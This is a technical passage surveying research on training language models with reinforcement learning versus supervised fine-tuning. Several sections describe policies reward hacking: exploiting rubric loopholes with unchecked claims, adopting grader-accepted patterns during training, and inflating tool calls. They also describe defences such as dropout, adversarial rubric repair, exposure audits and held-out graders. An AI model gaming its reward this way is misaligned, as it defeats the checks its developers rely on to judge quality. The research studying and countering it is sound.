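Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is most useful when a designer can't tell where the peak is.

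The best dropout rate also varies. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy did not improve in medicine at 50% dropout, and the 8-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse at 60% than with no dropout. Each setting had only one run. A related method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, did worse than the unchanged rubric, averaging 27.0 in medicine.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. The team's variant, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It improved Claude's scores further in both fields and at every model size. But neither version can add a requirement that the rubric lacks, so a policy can still gain by adding unchecked claims.

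### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor tries to find missing requirements in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. If the rubric checks only for the name, a response can say that Paris is in Asia and still get full marks. The method repeats a cycle to find such cases:

1. An attacking model writes a poor response designed to satisfy the current rubric.
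2. The grader checks whether it gets full marks, and another model confirms that its defect is real and serious.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader checks that the poor response now loses marks, and a reviewing model checks that the other valid criteria survive.

The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. The repaired rubrics stay short. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. The repairing model must also keep each criterion to a single requirement, which should reduce graders' mistakes with compound criteria.

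In tests on pairs of responses where one was known to be better, rubrics from a single prompt picked the better response 70.11% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 77.09% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the poor responses. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative.

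The evidence that this prevents reward hacking is indirect. The policies did well on scores that adjust for length and formatting, but the team did not track exploitation during training. The attacks are also based on a language model's predictions of what a policy might do, and the models that confirm defects can make mistakes. A policy trained for hundreds of steps may find weaknesses that seven rounds of attack missed.

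### Auditing exposure and knowing when to stop

An exposure audit estimates which known loopholes a policy is likely to exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured how often a judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the starting policy produced that pattern in 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as in one training run. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in their main runs. Before training starts, a designer can use the result to choose another judge or remove a pattern from the SFT data.

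Blocking one pattern may achieve little. When the team blocked the pattern it expected to take hold in two runs, another took over, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. An audit also covers only the patterns someone thought to include, and it predicts only which one will take hold first. In some runs, a pattern with a low initial exposure but a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one. Even if a policy writes such patterns as rarely as the unaltered Qwen model did, the 100 million attempts in Beam's training would contain about 11,000 of them.

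Held-out graders don't contribute to the reward, so they can reveal a decline that the training score doesn't show. In the medical run without dropout, the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, rose to 72%, while the score from Claude, the held-out grader, peaked at step 240 and then fell. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so the team used it only every 20 steps. But a held-out grader that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric omits. The rubric-free judges detected a loss of quality that the panel, grading by the rubric, had scored as a gain.

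Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no other grader. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the training code then computes how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is the average, per token, of

log policy(y | prompt) − log policy(y | prompt and rubric)

The gap is usually negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would when seeing it. In the medical run with the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. Across the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so if the rubric rewards long answers and doesn't penalize false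 claims, the gap can keep improving while the answers get worse. Only a judge who looks beyond the rubric will notice the decline.

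## When rule-based rewards help more than labelled examples

SFT is much cheaper than reinforcement learning if somebody can supply good examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), SFT of a 4-billion-parameter medical model took about half an hour, and a GRPO run usually took six to eight hours. In *MolHop* (2026), which trains models to design molecules, the two stages took about 3 and 18 hours. The extra expense is easiest to justify under these conditions:

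- Checking an answer is easier than writing one.
- The model already succeeds sometimes.
- Many different answers are acceptable.
- The rule covers most of what matters.
- Labelled examples are scarce or soon go out of date.

### When the rule changes after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning prepare a model for a changed rule. In a card game, the model must make 24 from four cards using arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states the current rule. In a navigation task, the model moves through a city using compass directions in training and words such as "left" in the test.

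The team first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives success under the changed rule, per problem for the cards and per step for navigation:

| Task | Shared starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
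| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT made the model worse at following the new rule than it had been at the start. Reinforcement learning produced small gains in the card game, and these depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The gain was about 0.5 points with one checked attempt per problem and 6 points with ten.

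The model also needed SFT before reinforcement learning. The checker could not extract answers from the original model's long, rambling responses, and every run that started from that model failed. Too much SFT was also a problem, because once it had entrenched the old rule, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new one.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure of SFT to its training prompts, which always stated the same rule, so the model could ignore it. To confirm this, they wrote a new rule into the prompt but scored the answers by the old one, and the SFT models usually did about as well as on their training task. When the training prompts stated many different rules, SFT models followed unseen ones well. Harder problems, such as games with five cards, also required examples with worked reasoning. With both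 changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning, but the worked reasoning came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks.

In the database example, therefore, a company that trains its model by SFT should vary the list of permitted tables from prompt to prompt, or the model may learn to ignore the list.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another imbalance in comparisons of RL with SFT. Their GRPO runs used eight responses per prompt, while SFT typically uses one. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO raised its average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did not reach that average, but SFT on as many responses as GRPO used reached it, even though 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers. The larger sets contained more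 of the rare solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think explains the improvement.

Their best SFT mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning. The mixture therefore passes on the results of a reinforcement learning run but still requires one. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the generalisation gap in vision-language models.

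### What the model forgets

A model can lose old skills while it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a yes/no reward and no KL penalty. They tried many settings of each method and tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost much of theirs, most sharply in mathematics.

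The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. This divergence is averaged over the original model's responses, whereas the KL penalty is averaged over the policy's. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, which the team could train to convergence.

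The classifier experiment shows why it matters whether a task has many acceptable answers. The network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT trained the network on one arbitrary set of correct labels, which could be far from its existing outputs. Reinforcement learning accepted all correct labels, so the network could settle on those closest to what it already produced. When the team gave SFT the correct labels that required the least change, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A database question also has many correct queries, and SFT on an expert's queries teaches the expert's style, which the company may not need.

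Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the difference comes from using the model's own responses or from penalising wrong ones. Training only on the model's own correct responses, sampled afresh at every step, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong responses but used no data generated by the model itself behaved like SFT.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found a similar difference in instruction following. Reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter grader beat SFT on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model, and only SFT made the model worse at mathematics. The paper partly explains this by citing evidence that reinforcement learning changes relatively few parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues had also seen this effect but traced it to rounding in a low-precision number format. With higher precision, the effect disappeared and the models performed just as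 well.

### Comparisons in chemistry, engineering, medicine and law

In chemistry, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer questions by calling software tools, about three times per question. They had an expert sequence of calls for each question. SFT taught the model to reproduce the sequences, and the reward for GRPO measured how closely the model's own calls matched them, so both methods needed the same expert work. The table shows the share of 200 test questions answered correctly, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

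| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| SFT | 65.5% | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| GRPO | 60.0% | 62.5% | 57.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

SFT beat GRPO on all three models. SFT trains on every token of the expert's solution, while GRPO trains on a single number per response. The SFT examples also ended with a full written answer, which the reward did not score. That omission may explain why GRPO after SFT improved Llama's tool calls but lowered its share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%. With 200 questions, part of that fall could be chance.

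Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured what GRPO adds after very good examples. Each of their synthetic engineering tasks describes a faulty AI training job and asks for the fault and the corrected settings. A program awards partial credit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 tasks, with perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks:

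| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in a changed form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Adding GRPO after SFT made a statistically significant difference only on the changed tasks. Sagtani and Garg suspect that SFT left too little variation for GRPO to learn from. The SFT model's three attempts earned identical scores on 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not mastered, so GRPO would have nothing to compare on those tasks. The design favoured SFT because the examples were free and flawless and the GRPO runs lasted only 60 steps.

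In medicine, Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, compared three methods on the same exam questions. Their reward for GRPO combines a language model's judgement with the overlap between the medical concepts in the response and those in the reference answer, plus a small penalty for repetition. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same concept. The table gives the reported share of exact matches:

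| Model | SFT | Preference training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 68.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 63.0% | collapsed |

GRPO's lead over SFT on Phi-3-mini is not statistically significant with 500 test questions, and the best result overall came from SFT on the largest model. The figures also need caution because Tanna and Jindal report an average word overlap of only 0.202 for Phi-3-mini after GRPO. An exact match has an overlap of 1, so 70% exact matches should give an average of at least 0.70. Their formula for the judge's part of the reward is also flawed because it depends only on how certain the judge is. A response earns full marks even when the judge is sure it deserves 0 out of 5.

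Reinforcement learning compares better on open-ended questions with rubrics, where no single answer is the right one. Wang and colleagues, whose distillation method reduced empty claims of compliance, also measured the simpler methods on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Health | Research questions | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.513 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
| GRPO | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
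| Distillation, then GRPO | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

The SFT examples came from a larger model with access to the rubrics, so both methods used the same criteria. Combining them worked better than using either alone, but on health questions, longer SFT led to lower scores after GRPO for two of the three models tested.

There is less evidence from law. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently outperformed SFT in legal translation. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes training models to turn laws into formal code, argues that SFT on an expert corpus is a useful start but not enough as the main method.

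Labels can also go out of date. Some of Dariani and colleagues' chemistry tools query live websites, and the team had to drop 57 of 1,623 training questions because the tools no longer returned the recorded results. Their reward relied on the same records, so reinforcement learning did not avoid the problem. A checker that needs only the current rule would avoid it. For example, if support staff gain access to another table, the company changes one entry in the checker's list. A policy that reads the permitted tables from its prompt may not need retraining.

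### New ability or more reliable old ability

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, examples have to supply whatever the model lacks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports that premise. Across several model families and training algorithms, it found the familiar pass@k pattern, in which reinforcement learning improves results with one attempt but worsens them with many. Before this training, the models could already produce the reasoning found in their later solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add new reasoning patterns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend a model's abilities.

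Success with one attempt and success with many attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 4% of the time. With 64 attempts at each problem, it has a 93% chance of solving that problem at least once. If training raises the single-attempt success rate to 60% on nine problems and lowers it to zero on the tenth, average success rises from 4% to 54% with one attempt but falls from 93% to 90% with 64.

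Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured accuracy with one attempt and with 64 attempts on counting problems with whole-number answers. With one attempt, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 42.5% of problems before GRPO and 70.1% to 77.1% after, depending on the training prompts. With 64 attempts, it solved 98.0% before GRPO and 95.7% to 96.7% after. However, a starting point of 98% leaves almost no room to show new ability, and 64 attempts allow some lucky guesses.

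The same experiment supports the condition that the model should already succeed sometimes. The untrained model solved 29.0% of the hardest third of the test problems when it always chose the most likely token. GRPO on prompts of mixed difficulty raised this to 58.0%. Such a gain is valuable even if it adds no new ability, because a user of the database assistant sees only one query and cannot pick the best of 64.

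### Rewards that ignore the answer

Accuracy can rise during reinforcement learning even if the reward is unrelated to accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Llama models mostly showed no such gains.

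A random reward favours no kind of response on average, so the improvement must come from another part of training and from what the model had already learned. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that results depend on the model. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science with noisy or proxy rewards could apply what they learned to new problems. Llama models could not, and neither could Qwen models trained on graph problems, because their pretraining had prepared them less well for these.

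Chaudhry's control runs used the same prompts and settings as GRPO on the mixed prompts but a different reward. When the model always chose its most likely token, accuracy was 67.3% before training, 78.7% with the correct reward, 63.7% with a reward for format alone and 47.7% with a random reward. Under this decoding method, accuracy improved only when the reward checked the answer. But when the model sampled its responses, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, which is half to two-thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers. If a study reported only sampled accuracy, readers could mistake better formatting for better counting.

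A convincing test of a rule-based reward should therefore include a run with a format-only reward and one with a random reward, preferably on more than one family of models. Chaudhry ran each control only once, so the results are rough. If SFT comes first, the SFT checkpoint is the right baseline. On Sagtani and Garg's changed tasks, the full pipeline beat the untrained model by 51.8 points, and SFT accounted for 51.5 of them.

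### A failure to learn theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, even when those beliefs are wrong. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried to teach it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.1 for the right format plus 1 for a correct answer. They trained on seven combinations of three datasets, using 900 problems from each.

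Accuracy rose sharply on the datasets used in training. On FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave, it rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. But no combination of training datasets helped much on OpenToM, a set of stories used only for testing. The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM with step-by-step reasoning, and the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on one dataset could also hurt performance on another. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered accuracy on FANToM to 14.5%.

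The results on HiToM, the third dataset, suggest what the model had learned. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the ball is, and a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is. The policy trained on questions up to the third order:

| Order of the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
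| Fourth, not used in training | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The model did best on fourth-order questions, which should be the hardest for a model that tracks beliefs. A program generated the stories from templates, so they probably contain patterns that reveal the answer. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model received the same reward for a correct answer whether it tracked the beliefs or spotted the pattern.

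Sarangi and Salam did not compare their policies with models trained with SFT, which might have learned the same shortcuts. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning does not always generalise as it did in the card game. A designer can check for this problem by testing the model on an entire dataset or question format kept out of training.

### Other ways to apply the same rule

Constrained decoding applies a rule while the model writes. At each step, a program removes every token that would break a grammar, such as the grammar of SQL or a specified JSON format, and the model chooses among the rest. Every finished output then fits the grammar, without any training. However, the program must be able to check the rule on incomplete text, and a length limit can still cut the output short.

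Constrained decoding can also distort content. Suppose a support worker asks about pay. The model starts a query 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and 99% of its queries use the forbidden salaries table. Constrained decoding blocks that table's name only after the model has started a query. So 90% of the outputs are still queries, but they now have to use permitted tables, which probably don't contain the answer.

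Resampling instead discards each complete output that fails the checker and tries again. In the pay example, 0.9% of all attempts are permitted queries and 10% are refusals, so about 92% of the outputs that pass are refusals. Resampling produces the distribution that Khalifa and colleagues derived for a hard rule. It takes 1/p attempts on average at a pass rate of p, which is ten attempts at 10% and 1.1 at 90%. Resampling guarantees that outputs follow the rule only if the checker is accurate, and the checker must work without a reference answer because users' questions don't come with one.

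SFT on passing responses requires sampling only once, during training. Chaudhry drew 192 responses per prompt from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. He tuned this method with 27 trial runs and used a standard recipe for GRPO, but GRPO was still 8.4 to 10.9 points more accurate, depending on the prompts. The kept responses came mostly from easy prompts. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 came from hard ones. Repeating the process three times with the updated model closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

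*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) made a similar comparison on questions about images, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on responses that had scored at least 0.7. This approach scored 38.3% and 64.5% on two tests of spatial reasoning, while reinforcement learning with the same checkers scored 44.0% and 69.5%. The two were close on a counting test, at 74.5% and 75.9%.

Preference training uses pairs of a passing and a failing response. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the passing response more likely relative to the failing one and needs no new samples during training. Pan and colleagues describe it as efficient and stable but note that the pairs stay fixed while the model's behaviour changes. Tanna and Jindal used random wrong options from the exam as the failing responses, and DPO did worse than SFT on two of their three models. They suspect that these options were too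 obviously wrong to teach strong models much. *ProMedical* (2026) compared algorithms using the same medical rubric, and GRPO scored 76.39%, ahead of PPO and DPO.

| Method | What it guarantees in use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Every finished output fits the grammar | A grammar, and possibly worse content |
| Resampling | Every returned output passes the checker | Extra attempts for every request |
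| SFT on passing responses | Nothing | One round of sampling and a short training run |
| Preference training | Nothing | Pairs of passing and failing responses for many prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | Sampling and grading throughout training |

### Valid structure with correct content

Dariani and colleagues' chemistry assistant must choose the right tool calls and write them in JSON. After SFT and GRPO, the software could read every call from the two larger models, but those models answered only 68.5% and 64.0% of the questions correctly.

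Constrained decoding could enforce valid JSON from the start. If each call had a 95% chance of being valid, three calls in a row would all be valid only 86% of the time, and a grammar would remove those failures. A designer can use the same grammar when sampling responses for GRPO. Every response in a group then has valid JSON, so training can focus on content. The training code must compute probabilities over only the permitted tokens, or it will update a different distribution from the one it sampled.

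SFT can teach the model which tools to use and how to report the results. About 1,400 examples raised Qwen-2.5-7B's share of correct answers from 54.0% to 65.5%. When GRPO starts from this model, more of its groups contain a good response to reinforce.

GRPO can then improve the choice of tool calls, if the reward penalises unnecessary ones. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded the policy for making the expert's calls but did not penalise extra ones, it made about 18 calls per question instead of three, and in 97% of cases it reached the call limit before answering. Penalising extra calls solved this. They also tried rewarding answers that reported the tools' results, but the checker accepted only exact matches. Only 57% of the reported numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%. Allowing a 1% margin would probably have made this reward more useful.

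The tools also catch some mistakes when the assistant is in use. A call with a misspelt argument name returns an error, and the trained models could correct the call and try again. SFT cannot have taught them this, because the expert sequences contain only successful calls. The tools do not catch a valid call that requests the wrong property of a molecule, so the assistant has to learn to avoid such mistakes in training, or a chemist has to notice them in the answer.
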